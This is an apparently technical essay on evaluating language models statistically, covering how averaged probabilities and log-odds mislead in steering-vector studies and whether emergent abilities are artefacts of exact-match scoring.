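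The elicitation rate estimates the arithmetic mean, over scenarios, of the probability that a conversation earns at least a 7. That cutoff decides whether the behavior occurred in one sampled conversation, so the rate is not a share above half in the sense used for Perez's results. Finding the share of scenarios on which the behavior is more likely than not would take repeated runs of each scenario. In a separate experiment, Gupta and colleagues ran 50 scenarios five times each. Scenarios with very high or very low average grades gave consistent results, while results for those in the middle varied between runs. The mean probability and the share above half can differ most on a suite with many scenarios in the middle.

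Using Bloom's other summary, the average grade, could reverse a ranking. A model that always earns a 6 has an elicitation rate of zero and an average grade of 6. A model that earns a 9 in 30% of conversations and a 1 in the rest has a rate of 30% and an average grade of 3.4. The rate is a better measure of severe cases, but it misses a model that is mildly sycophantic in every conversation.

Gupta and colleagues released the configuration files for the benchmarks, with descriptions of the behaviors and example transcripts. Others can use these to run a comparable suite, but Bloom normally generates new scenarios for each run, so a difference between two runs could come from the scenarios as well as from how the grades are summarized. A researcher would need the original grade of every conversation to repeat nostalgebraist's check on the published figures.

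## Effects on single items and effects on the average

Suppose a developer adds a steering vector to a model and wants to know how much more often the model now shows some behavior. The developer could compute the change on each item and average the changes, or average the per-item probabilities with and without the vector and compare the two averages. Both methods give the same number when the change is measured as a difference in probability, but usually not when it is measured as a change in odds.

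Suppose the vector multiplies the odds of the behavior by 9 on two items, which have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The first item's odds rise from 1/9 to 1, so its probability rises to 0.5. The second item's odds rise from 9 to 81, so its probability rises to 0.988. The mean probability rises from 0.5 to 0.744, and the odds of that mean rise from 1 to 2.9. Someone who saw only the mean probabilities would conclude that the vector roughly tripled the odds, although it multiplied them by 9 on every item. The mean log-odds rises from 0 to 2.197, which is ln 9, so it gives the right factor.

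### Why the overall odds ratio is smaller

An *odds ratio* is the odds of an outcome with a treatment divided by the odds without it. Statisticians call it *noncollapsible* because it can have the same value in every subgroup and a different value in the population as a whole. *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference* (Greenland, Robins and Pearl, 1999) gives an example with two groups of 1,000 people each.

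| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the outcome without treatment | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of the outcome with treatment | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Difference | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| Ratio of the chances | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Odds ratio | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.25 |

The treatment raises the odds by 167% in each group but by only 125% overall. The same people make up the population in both rows, so this gap isn't a bias. Greenland and colleagues explain that a treatment's effect on the overall odds of a population is not the average of its effects on the members. The difference in probability is such an average, so it is 20 points both in each group and overall. The ratio of the probabilities differs between the groups, at 1.33 and 2.00, but the overall ratio of 1.50 is still an average of the two, weighted by each group's untreated probability.

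The size of the discrepancy depends on how far apart the items are. If the log-odds of an item with probability p rise by a small amount d, its probability rises by about p(1 − p)d. Items near 0 or 1 therefore barely move. Now let m be the mean of the probabilities and v their variance. The average of p(1 − p) over the items is m(1 − m) − v, so the mean probability rises by about d × (m(1 − m) − v). Converting this rise back to log-odds means dividing by m(1 − m), which gives

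change in the log-odds of the mean ≈ d × (1 − v / (m(1 − m)))

The factor in brackets is 1 if all items have the same probability, and it falls toward 0 as some items approach 0 and others approach 1. For items at 0.1 and 0.9 it is 0.36, so a small shift of the same size in both items appears in the average at about 36% of that size. The approximation is less accurate for large shifts, because they move the items far from their starting probabilities. The ninefold change above, for example, appears in the average at 49% of its size.

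The same published averages can therefore result from quite different effects on single items. In Panickssery and colleagues' corrigibility test, the mean probability rose from 0.57 to 0.83. Assuming the vector multiplied every item's odds by the same factor, that factor was 3.7 if every item started at 0.57, but 8.5 if half started at 0.95 and half at 0.19. Comparisons between models have the same problem. In De Marez and colleagues' data, log-odds were much more widely spread in instruction-tuned models than in base models, so the same shift in every item's log-odds would tend to change a tuned model's average less.

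If an intervention adds the same amount to every item's log-odds, the mean log-odds changes by that amount. This property underlies external Bayesianity in opinion pooling, but it is useful here only if interventions shift all items by similar amounts. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) offers some support for that assumption. It models a language model as weighing two competing concepts. In this model, steering adds a constant to the log-odds between them, in proportion to the vector's strength, and examples in the prompt add to the same log-odds. The paper used the model to predict how many examples it would take for one concept to overtake the other at a given steering strength, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed crossover points. This is good evidence that log-odds are a sensible scale for steering,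 but weaker evidence that every item shifts by the same amount, and tests on single items show that many do not.

### When the two averages disagree about the direction

If the shifts differ between items, a behavior can become more common by mean log-odds but less common by mean probability, or the reverse. In this invented example, a vector makes a behavior more likely on an item where it was rare and less likely on an item where it was common.

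| | Without the vector | With the vector | Change in probability | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.001 | 0.05 | +0.049 | +3.96 |
| Item 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.300 | −1.39 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.275 | −0.126 | +1.29 |

If users sent these two prompts equally often, the behavior would occur in about 400 of 1,000 conversations without the vector and 275 with it. Yet the mean log-odds rises by 1.29, which looks like a substantial increase. This happens because a rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.05 is about as large on the log-odds scale as a rise from 0.12 to 0.88.

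The mean log-odds reflects a real change here, since the behavior became 50 times as likely on the first item. That could be the most important result if the first item is a request where the behavior would do serious harm. But the evaluator would then want to report that item separately, because a mean of +1.29 doesn't show which item rose or how common the behavior is now.

This kind of reversal requires the vector to raise the probability on some items and lower it on others, since neither average could fall if every item's probability rose. But the two averages can still rank two vectors differently when no item's probability falls. Suppose two items start at 0.5 and 0.01. One vector raises the first item to 0.7 and leaves the second unchanged, while another leaves the first unchanged and raises the second to 0.05. The first vector produces the larger gain in mean probability (0.10 against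 0.02), but the second produces the larger gain in mean log-odds (0.83 against 0.42). A researcher comparing steering methods, or deciding which layer of the model to steer, could easily encounter this disagreement.

### Steering vectors that work only on average

Tan and colleagues published the first systematic study of steering on single items in 2024. They tested two chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, on 40 datasets, mostly from a collection by Perez and colleagues. To build a steering vector, they gave the model each training question twice, once with the answer that shows the behavior and once with the opposite answer, and averaged the differences between the model's internal activations. They then added the vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times its original size, and recorded the log-odds of the behavior as the gap between the two answers' logits.

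The summary measure, *steerability*, is the slope of a straight line fitted to the average logit gaps at the seven strengths. A slope of 2 means that each unit of strength adds about 2 to the log-odds on average. Averaging the gaps and then fitting a line gives the same slope as fitting a line to each item and then averaging the slopes. But converting the average logit gap to a probability generally gives a different result from converting each item's gap and then averaging the probabilities.

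The slopes for single items varied widely. On some datasets, such as one about accepting a neutral change of goals, most items clustered around a positive slope. On others, such as one about preferring immediate rewards, the items formed two clusters. Sometimes one cluster had negative slopes, so the vector made the behavior less likely on those items. Tan and colleagues call such items *anti-steerable*, and on several datasets they made up almost half of the total. A vector unrelated to the behavior would also move about half of the items the wrong way, so on those datasets the steering vector was little better than chance at moving items in the intended direction.

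Part of the cause was the answer format. The researchers had randomized which letter stood for the behavior, but the models were still easier to steer toward one letter than the other, and the favored letter differed between datasets. Suppose a vector adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the behavior and 1.5 to the log-odds of answering (B). The log-odds of the behavior then rise by 2 on items where (B) shows the behavior and fall by 1 on items where (A) does. With equal numbers of each, the mean log-odds rises by 0.5, but half of the items move the wrong way.

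The mean probability might hardly change in that case. If the unsteered model preferred (B), its probability of showing the behavior might be 0.88 on one half of the items and 0.12 on the other. The vector would move these probabilities to 0.98 and 0.05, raising the mean by only 1.5 percentage points. Without the push toward (B), the vector would have raised the mean by 5.3 points.

Tan and colleagues remark that the logit gap and the probability put cases in the same order, which is true of single items. If an evaluator compares each item once with the vector and once without it, the share of items that move the wrong way is therefore the same on both scales. A slope through seven points could have a different sign on each scale for an item whose probability rises and then falls as the strength increases, but this is probably uncommon. The two scales need not agree on averages over a dataset,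 so using mean probabilities could change the ranking of datasets by steerability and the choice of the best layer to steer.

### How common wrong-way items are

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, checked whether a better way of building the steering vector would help. Using Llama-2-7B-chat and 36 datasets of the same kind, they built vectors from seven types of prompt, with or without instructions and worked examples. They used 250 training items for each vector and tested it on 500 others by comparing the logit gap with and without steering.

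All seven types of prompt raised the average logit gap across the datasets, and none was clearly best. But between 29% and 43% of all items moved in the opposite direction. On single datasets, this share ranged from 3% to 50%. On the six datasets that were hardest to steer, about half of the items moved the wrong way, and the average also moved the wrong way with some types of prompt.

By a rough calculation, the average effect was small compared with the variation between items. If the shifts followed a bell curve and 29% of them went the wrong way, the average shift would be 0.55 standard deviations above zero. If 43% went the wrong way, it would be 0.18 standard deviations above zero. With thousands of items, an average of that size could have a very narrow error bar and still be a poor guide to any one item.

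Braun and colleagues also found a way to predict which datasets would have this problem. A steering vector is an average of activation differences, one from each training item. When those differences pointed in similar directions, the vector had larger effects and moved fewer items the wrong way. When they were scattered, few items shared the direction of the average. Vectors also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer treatment in a master's thesis, measures the size of the effect and its reliability separately. It concludes that a single straight direction is too simple to represent some behaviors.

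These studies used older, fairly small models and two-option questions, so the percentages may not carry over to current systems or to free text. The variation between items is harder to dismiss, because it appeared in both models that Tan and colleagues used and with all seven ways of building the vector.

### Vectors with the wrong sign

Sometimes the average itself moves in the wrong direction. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied vectors inside attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. Some of these vectors were very good at distinguishing text with a concept from text without it, but consistently suppressed the concept when added. They observed this in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, across five concepts.

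Reversing the sign of such a vector fixes the average. Torop and colleagues identify which vectors need reversing by steering one head and checking whether later heads respond as if the concept were present or absent. This doesn't require generating text. Flipping signs based on this check improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%.

Flipping a vector's sign helps much less when only a minority of items move the wrong way. If a vector moves 40% of items the wrong way, its reverse would move roughly 60% the wrong way. Torop and colleagues also define a vector's effect as its average score over prompts, so the measured effect can improve while some items still move the wrong way.

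### Predicting and reducing wrong-way effects

Other recent work adjusts the vector or its strength. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, Becker, Chu and Lao (2026) choose a separate strength for each prompt. Their method measures how similar the prompt's concept is to the steering vector, uses that similarity to set the center and width of a bell curve, and draws candidate strengths from the curve. On one dataset, the steering went in the intended direction on 72.6% of prompts, 30.6 points more than with the standard method, which therefore succeeded on only 42%.

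Across the tests, the new method improved the logit gap on over 77% of prompts, but not on the rest. The method also evaluates candidate strengths by their effect on the logit gap, which is the same measure used in the results, so some of the improvement may come from this selection. When tuning the intervention, Becker and colleagues take a weighted geometric mean of a score for text quality and concept, the share of items that do not move the wrong way, and the average logit shift, so a large average shift can't make up for a very high share of items that move the wrong way.

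*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) removes the parts of a steering vector that lie along directions in which a tiny change has a large and erratic effect on the model's output. These directions account for only about 1% to 5% of a typical vector's squared length. Steering along them alone gave wrong-way rates of 53% to 100% in 36 combinations of model, task and layer. Removing them improved open-ended text in all 25 conditions tested, according to automatic classifiers.

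Their wrong-way rates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because they use the probability of a target word minus the probability of an opposing word, without rescaling the two to sum to one. Without that rescaling, the probability difference and the logit gap can move in opposite directions even for a single item. If steering lowers the target word from 0.4 to 0.2 and the opposing word from 0.1 to 0.02, with other words taking up the rest, the difference shrinks from 0.30 to 0.18. The logit gap grows, because the target goes from four times to ten times as likely as the opposing word.

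Azizi and colleagues also note that cleaning the vector barely changes measurements taken at the first word. The improvement in the finished text therefore doesn't show that fewer items moved the wrong way at the first word, where most of the studies above measured.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million finished replies from three small steered models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts at many steering strengths. A model classified each reply as lacking the concept, using it successfully, or being incoherent. After excluding cases where the unsteered reply already showed the concept, they found overall success rates of 11% to 23%, depending on the model and the type of vector. Those rates include strengths that were far too low or too high, so they understate what a well-chosen strength can do.

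As the steering strength increased, the share of successful replies rose and then fell. The best range differed widely between concepts and somewhat less between prompts, so a single strength can be too weak for one concept and too strong for another. An average measure of how much of the concept appears would not show when the steering is too strong. In one example, a model steered toward emojis answered a question about machine learning with a string of emojis, which would score very well on such a measure.

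Fan and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the model's internal state over the first few words. On concepts that were not in its training data, the classifier scored about 0.7 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives the three outcomes equal weight and has a maximum of 1. This is accurate enough to avoid a lot of trial and error when choosing a strength, but it doesn't guarantee the result on any particular prompt.

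A simpler test predicts which concepts are steerable. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures how strongly the steering direction favors the target word when passed straight to the model's output layer. This score had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with steerability across five models. It can help developers avoid unsteerable concepts, but because it covers a whole concept, it can't identify the prompts on which an otherwise good vector will backfire.

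### Which effect to report

A developer who wants to know what users will experience should report the change in mean probability. Differences in probability are collapsible, meaning that the effect on any mix of prompts is the average of the per-item effects, weighted by how often each kind of prompt occurs. A developer whose users ask different questions can apply their own weights to the same per-item differences. A mean log-odds shift doesn't allow this without the starting probabilities, and in the two-item example above it has the wrong sign.

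The log-odds shift is more useful for studying how a vector works inside the model, or for comparing its strength on behaviors that start at very different rates. A vector that raises the probability of one behavior from 0.5 to 0.73 and of another from 0.95 to 0.98 adds about 1 to the log-odds of each, though the probabilities rise by 23 and 3 percentage points. A report of the mean shift should include the spread across items, because the mean describes a typical item only if the spread is small.

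Large effects on single items can cancel out in either mean. Greenland and colleagues describe an extreme case in which half of a population would have the outcome only with the treatment and the other half only without it. The outcome rate is 50% either way, so the average effect is zero even though the treatment affects everyone. A medical trial can't detect this because each patient gets only one of the two treatments, but an evaluator can run every item both ways and count how many outcomes change.

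How much such cancellation matters depends on the purpose of the steering. A developer who wants shorter answers can accept a few longer ones if the average length falls. But if the aim is to stop a model from endorsing users' false beliefs about their medication, fewer endorsements about one drug don't make up for more about another. In that case, the developer should report the share of items that got worse and look at those items individually.

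The wrong-way share counts a drop of 0.001 the same as a drop of 0.5, so it needs a minimum size for a change to count. It is also unreliable when evaluators have to estimate the probabilities by counting outputs, as they usually do with reasoning models. Suppose a vector raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.5 on every item, and the evaluator draws ten outputs per item with the vector and ten without. About 25% of the items would appear to move the wrong way through chance alone. Evaluators can reduce this error by drawing more outputs per item, but not by adding items. Comparing two unsteered runs would at least show how much apparent movement comes from sampling.

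These problems are a good reason to show the whole distribution. A chart could plot each item's probability without the vector against its probability with it. Items below the diagonal moved the wrong way, and their distance from it shows by how much. Tan and colleagues found the two clusters in some of their datasets by looking at a distribution of this kind, and they found the models' bias by splitting the items by answer letter. An average would not have shown the clusters or the bias.

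A chart that shows each item's probability before and after the change is more informative than one that shows only the shift in log-odds, because the effect of that shift on the probability depends on where the item started. With 40 datasets and several models, there would be too many charts to compare by eye, so a paper would still need a table of averages. Releasing the pairs of probabilities in a file takes little effort and lets readers calculate a different average if they prefer one.

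## Whether emergent abilities are produced by the metric

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of examples. On a test of short sums and multiplications, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then did far better at 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion. Extending the flat line through the smaller models' scores would not have predicted either jump.

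Flat scores sometimes misled experts. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, and its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general kind, with about eight times the compute, and PaLM scored above chance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sudden jumps in performance called emergent abilities come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. They distinguish two properties of these abilities, sharpness and unpredictability. Both matter for safety because a dangerous ability might appear without warning.

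### How scoring could produce a jump

The argument starts from scaling laws. Suppose that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as its number of parameters N grows, where c and a are positive constants:

loss(N) = (N/c)^(−a)

Since the loss is −ln p, the probability of the correct token is

p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

Many tests use *exact match*, which counts an answer as right only if every token is right. If the answer has k tokens and the errors are independent, then

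accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^k

Schaeffer and colleagues contrast this with *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. Its average is roughly k(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises.

The table uses invented numbers. Each tenfold increase in size halves the loss, and the answers have five tokens.

| Relative size | Loss per token | Probability per token | Exact match | Edit distance |
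|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.135 | 0.005% | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.607 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.779 | 29% | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.125 | 0.882 | 54% | 0.6 |

On a test with 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, and the next one would score zero about half the time. The ability would seem absent and then appear, although the edit distance falls steadily from each model to the next.

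*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) derives how answer length affects the model size at which an ability becomes visible. Raising p to the power k multiplies the loss by k, and making the model k^(1/a) times as large divides the loss by k, so the two effects cancel. In the table, a is 0.30, so a model needs to be about 210 times as large to reach a given accuracy on five-token answers as on one-token answers.

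Exact match therefore moves the accuracy curve to the right without changing its shape when model size is plotted on a logarithmic axis, as in most scaling charts. With the numbers above, accuracy climbs from 1% to 50% over a 540-fold increase in size, whatever the length of the answer. So exact match explains well why small models seem to have no ability at all, but it is a weaker explanation for a jump between two models of similar size. For accuracy to climb from 1% to 50% within a tenfold increase in size, the loss on the task would have to fall by a factor of 6.6 over that range, much faster than it does in the table.

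### The tests by Schaeffer and colleagues

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested GPT-3 models of four sizes on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. For answers with four or five digits, accuracy seemed to jump as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved steadily with size.

They then went back to accuracy and generated more test questions. All the models scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as the formula predicts. This result is more persuasive than the first because it keeps the original measure. But there were only four model sizes, and the largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next, so the data can't show how abruptly accuracy rises between sizes.

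The second test used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed any sign of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, over 92% of the cases used either exact match or *multiple choice grade*, which gives a point if the model's most probable option is correct.

If a model had really acquired an ability, most reasonable metrics should show it. But the 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use each metric. If researchers scored 90% of all tasks by these two metrics, about 90% of the emergent abilities would appear under them even if the metric made no difference. Schaeffer and colleagues note that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

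They also took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple choice grade jumped and scored them by the Brier score instead. The jumps disappeared.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created apparent jumps on purpose. Small networks that classify images of handwritten digits improved smoothly with size. When they gave the networks credit only for classifying a whole set of images correctly, the ability seemed to emerge suddenly. This shows that a metric can create an apparent jump, but not that metrics created the jumps in language models. They say that their paper doesn't rule out emergent abilities in language models.

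### Items of unequal difficulty

The formula p = exp(−loss) is exact for a single token. It gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities when applied to the average loss of a whole test, and this is lower than their arithmetic mean by an amount called the Jensen gap. Raising the result to a power makes the error much larger.

Suppose all answers have five tokens, and the probability per token is 0.99 on half of the items and 0.5 on the other half. The model gets 95% of the first half right and 3% of the second, for a true accuracy of 49%. The average loss is 0.352, so the formula gives a probability per token of 0.704 and an accuracy of 17%. Using the arithmetic mean of the two probabilities, 0.745, gives an accuracy of 23%, still less than half the true accuracy.

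In an appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues call their assumption of a constant error rate "empirically false". They also replace the average accuracy with the exponential of the average log accuracy, which they call "an approximation that would make most mathematicians cry". This step isn't needed for a single item with independent errors, because one can multiply the probabilities. For a test with unequal items, it replaces an arithmetic mean with a geometric one.

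Differences in loss between items also change the shape of the curve. The next table uses the same average losses and five-token answers as the first. In its last column, half the items have a tenth of the average loss and the other half have 1.9 times the average.

| Relative size | Average loss per token | Exact match, equal items | Exact match, unequal items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.005% | 18% |
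| 10 | 1 | 0.7% | 30% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 8% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 29% | 49% |
| 10,000 | 0.125 | 54% | 62% |

Exact match produces a flat start followed by a rise only if most items become solvable at about the same model size. When items differ in difficulty, the flat start disappears, even with the same metric and average loss. Additions of two four-digit numbers are fairly similar in difficulty, so the metric should explain a sharp jump there well. On a test that mixes easy and hard questions, a sharp jump is more likely to have some other cause.

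The same applies to multiple choice grade. A model that guesses among four options gets about a quarter of the items right, so some items are already on each side of the threshold. For the score to jump, many of the remaining items would have to cross the threshold within a narrow range of model sizes.

Averages can also make sudden changes look gradual. If success on each of a hundred items jumped from 0 to 1, but at a different model size for each item, average accuracy would rise smoothly. A smooth average therefore doesn't show that individual abilities develop smoothly.

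Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, grouped questions by difficulty and found a third effect of averaging. As models grew, performance on hard questions first got worse and then better, while performance on easy questions improved, declined, and then improved steadily. At first the two trends canceled out, so overall performance was flat. For example, if the score on easy questions rises from 50% to 60% while the score on hard ones falls from 30% to 20%, the average of the two stays at 40%. Overall performance began to rise sharply once larger models started doing better on the easy questions again. Because the flat line comes from averaging over items, changing how each item is scored may not reveal the two trends, but plotting the groups separately does.

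The assumption of independent errors matters too. When each token has a 0.8 probability of being correct, a five-token answer is right 33% of the time if errors are independent, but 80% of the time if they always occur together. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the errors aren't independent, but defend the formula by arguing that its curves look like the published ones.

### Whether the loss improves smoothly on the task itself

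Scaling laws usually describe the average loss over a large body of general text, and the loss on the answers to one task may behave differently. In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's performance jumped. On all six, the loss improved even among models whose scores were still near chance. Small models were therefore changing in a way that the usual scores did not show, as Schaeffer and colleagues later argued.

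But on the three tasks that required written answers, the loss also began to fall faster at the same model size where the score jumped. Jason Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, points to transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, where this "elbow" in the loss curve is large. Exact match can't have caused the elbow, because the loss isn't calculated using exact match.

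Wei and colleagues also rescored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit, and the jump remained under all of them. This is weaker evidence than the bend in the loss, because partial credit doesn't guarantee a smooth curve. In simulations, Schaeffer and colleagues found that one such metric, ROUGE-L-Sum, drops sharply when the per-token error rate rises slightly.

On the three multiple-choice tasks, the average loss fell for both the right and wrong options as the models grew, even though the probabilities of all the options add up to one. Wei and colleagues explain that larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities, so the averages contained fewer very large losses.

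Raising the sampling temperature had the same effect in the earlier example with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, where the average loss fell for both answers while the arithmetic mean stayed at 0.5. Larger models could likewise become less overconfident without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Loss can therefore fall steadily just because calibration improves. On all three tasks, performance rose substantially as the losses on right and wrong options eventually separated.

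Du, Zeng and colleagues make a similar objection to the Brier score in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on (A) has an average Brier score of 1.5 if each option is right equally often. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model has learned anything about the questions, so only scores below 0.75 indicate real progress. Du and colleagues apply this test to the four LaMDA tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues had rescored. They must assume that the published scores were divided by the number of options, which would make the scores for uniform guessing 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16. Under that assumption, only the largest LaMDA model beats uniform guessing, so the smooth curves are consistent with an ability that appears only at the largest model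 size.

Du and colleagues also trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. They compared the scores with each model's *training loss*, its average loss over the training text. Models with the same training loss had about the same scores, regardless of size.

On eight of the datasets, performance improved from the beginning. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the training loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. These four were the exam benchmark MMLU, a Chinese equivalent called C-Eval, the grade-school math benchmark GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

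To check whether the metric was responsible, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the average probability of the right option, an arithmetic mean that applies no threshold and raises nothing to a power. Like accuracy, this score stayed at the level of guessing until the same point. Rescaling the vertical axis can't turn a flat line into a rising one. MMLU is also large enough to detect progress, because with 14,042 questions the standard error of an accuracy near 25% is only about 0.4 percentage points.

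This result is good evidence that the metric doesn't explain every case. However, Du and colleagues scored GSM8K only by exact match, so its flat stretch could reflect success rates too low to detect. Scores on all four datasets rose gradually after the threshold, which supports a late start more than a sudden jump. The threshold of 2.2 depends on the training text and how the model divides text into tokens, so it doesn't carry over to other models.

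*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern in two families of models. As the models grew, their loss on MMLU fell smoothly while their accuracy stayed almost flat. In relative terms, loss improved about 48 times as much as accuracy on MMLU, compared with 0.26 times as much on arithmetic. The paper concludes that the models learn to give wrong answers confidently. But confident mistakes would tend to raise the loss on the right answers, and a model can lower its loss just by learning the format. Suppose a model knows none of the answers. At first it puts 40% of its probability on the four option letters, split evenly, and later it puts all of it there, still split evenly. Its loss on the right letter falls from 2.30 to 1.39, while its accuracy stays at 25%.

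### Jason Wei's replies

Wei's main reply to the criticism is that people often care about exact match. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it wouldn't help the user, and the amount of credit would be arbitrary. This reply is convincing for arithmetic and for code that either runs or doesn't. If exact match is the right measure for a task, the smooth curves in edit distance still correctly describe the models' outputs, but they don't change the size at which a model becomes useful.

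Wei also argues that a smooth measure matters only if it helps predict the measure people care about. He had seen no substantial evidence that it does, and he and his colleagues had not been able to predict the jumps from the losses in the 2022 appendix. Others had objected that the curves would look smooth if researchers trained models of enough different sizes. Wei accepts this in theory, but replies that extending the flat part of the curve would still give the wrong forecast.

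In the first table above, the loss changes smoothly and predicts the jump in accuracy. Extending the trend in the losses of the three smallest models gives a forecast of 54% accuracy for the largest, although the accuracies of the first two are practically zero. But a forecaster also needs to know how the loss varies between items. In the second table, an average loss of 2 corresponds to an accuracy of almost zero if the items are alike and 18% if they aren't. OpenAI had partly dealt with this by sorting coding problems by difficulty before it forecast GPT-4's pass rates, and later methods predict accuracy from loss more generally.

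### Measuring very low success rates with PassUntil

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) agree with Wei that a forecast should predict the measure people care about, and with Schaeffer and colleagues that small models may have success rates too low for an ordinary test to detect. To detect these low rates, they have the model attempt each question many times instead of adding questions.

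The *PassUntil* method samples answers to a question until r of them pass, where r is usually 1 or 2. If this takes K samples, the estimated pass rate is r/K. Easy questions need only a few samples, while hard ones can take many more, up to a limit of about 100,000. The method works only if guessing almost never succeeds. On a question with four options, lucky guesses would hide any small improvement.

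Hu and colleagues prove that r/K is the maximum likelihood estimate, the pass rate that makes the observed result most probable. It can still be too high on average. If the true pass rate is 1% and r is 1, the average estimate is 4.7%, because a lucky early success gives a very high estimate. With r = 2, the average estimate is 1.9%, and using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead would remove the bias. The bias affects both the forecasts and the measured results, so it distorts a comparison between them less than it distorts the pass rates themselves.

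To test whether pass rates are predictable, Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different data, with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They assumed that a pass rate follows exp(−cN^(−a)), the same form as Schaeffer and colleagues' formula, and used the models up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the results of the largest. In one version they fitted a single curve to the average pass rate over all questions. In the other they fitted a curve to each question and averaged the predictions. For questions that small models almost never passed, this second version also used the loss on the correct answers.

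| Test | Measured pass rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast from single questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Fitting single questions gave the better forecast in three of the four cases, as expected if questions differ in difficulty. Hu and colleagues highlight the first row, where the relative error is only 0.05%, but the same method was off by 19% on Emoji Movie, a BIG-Bench task. The largest model is also only 1.6 times the size of the next, so these forecasts don't extrapolate far. More importantly, small models had pass rates of about one in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with model size. Researchers had commonly cited Emoji Movie as an example of emergence.

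### Two theorems about the shape of the curve

The assumed formula gives a simple way to recognize tasks that don't follow it. If a pass rate P follows exp(−cN^(−a)), then

ln(−ln P) = ln c − a ln N

which is a straight line when plotted against ln N. If the line bends so that it falls more and more steeply, performance improves faster than the formula predicts. Hu and colleagues call this *accelerated emergence*.

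Their first theorem about the curve's shape concerns tasks with several steps, which many researchers had suspected of causing emergence. If the success rate of each step follows the formula and all steps must succeed, the losses of the steps add up, and the curve bends the other way, toward slower improvement. Suppose two steps have losses of 8 and 2, and each tenfold increase in size divides the first by 4 and the second by 1.25. The total loss goes from 10 to 3.6, 1.8 and 1.1, so it falls by a factor of 2.8, then 2.0, then 1.5. Improvement slows because the step that improves quickly soon has little loss left, so most of the remaining loss comes from the step that improves slowly.

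The second theorem assumes that a model contains several *circuits*, parts of the network that can each solve the task, and that the model's pass rate equals that of its best circuit. If each circuit follows the formula, the overall curve follows the lowest of several straight lines at each model size, so it bends toward faster improvement. A circuit that improves slowly with size may be the best one in small models, until one that improves faster overtakes it.

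Hu and colleagues found accelerated emergence on five of eight tasks in which a model has to pick up unusual patterns from examples. On the other three, some small models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, which left too few data points. A formula with two circuits fitted the curves better than the standard one, but this is unsurprising because it has four adjustable constants instead of two. Hu and colleagues describe their validation as superficial.

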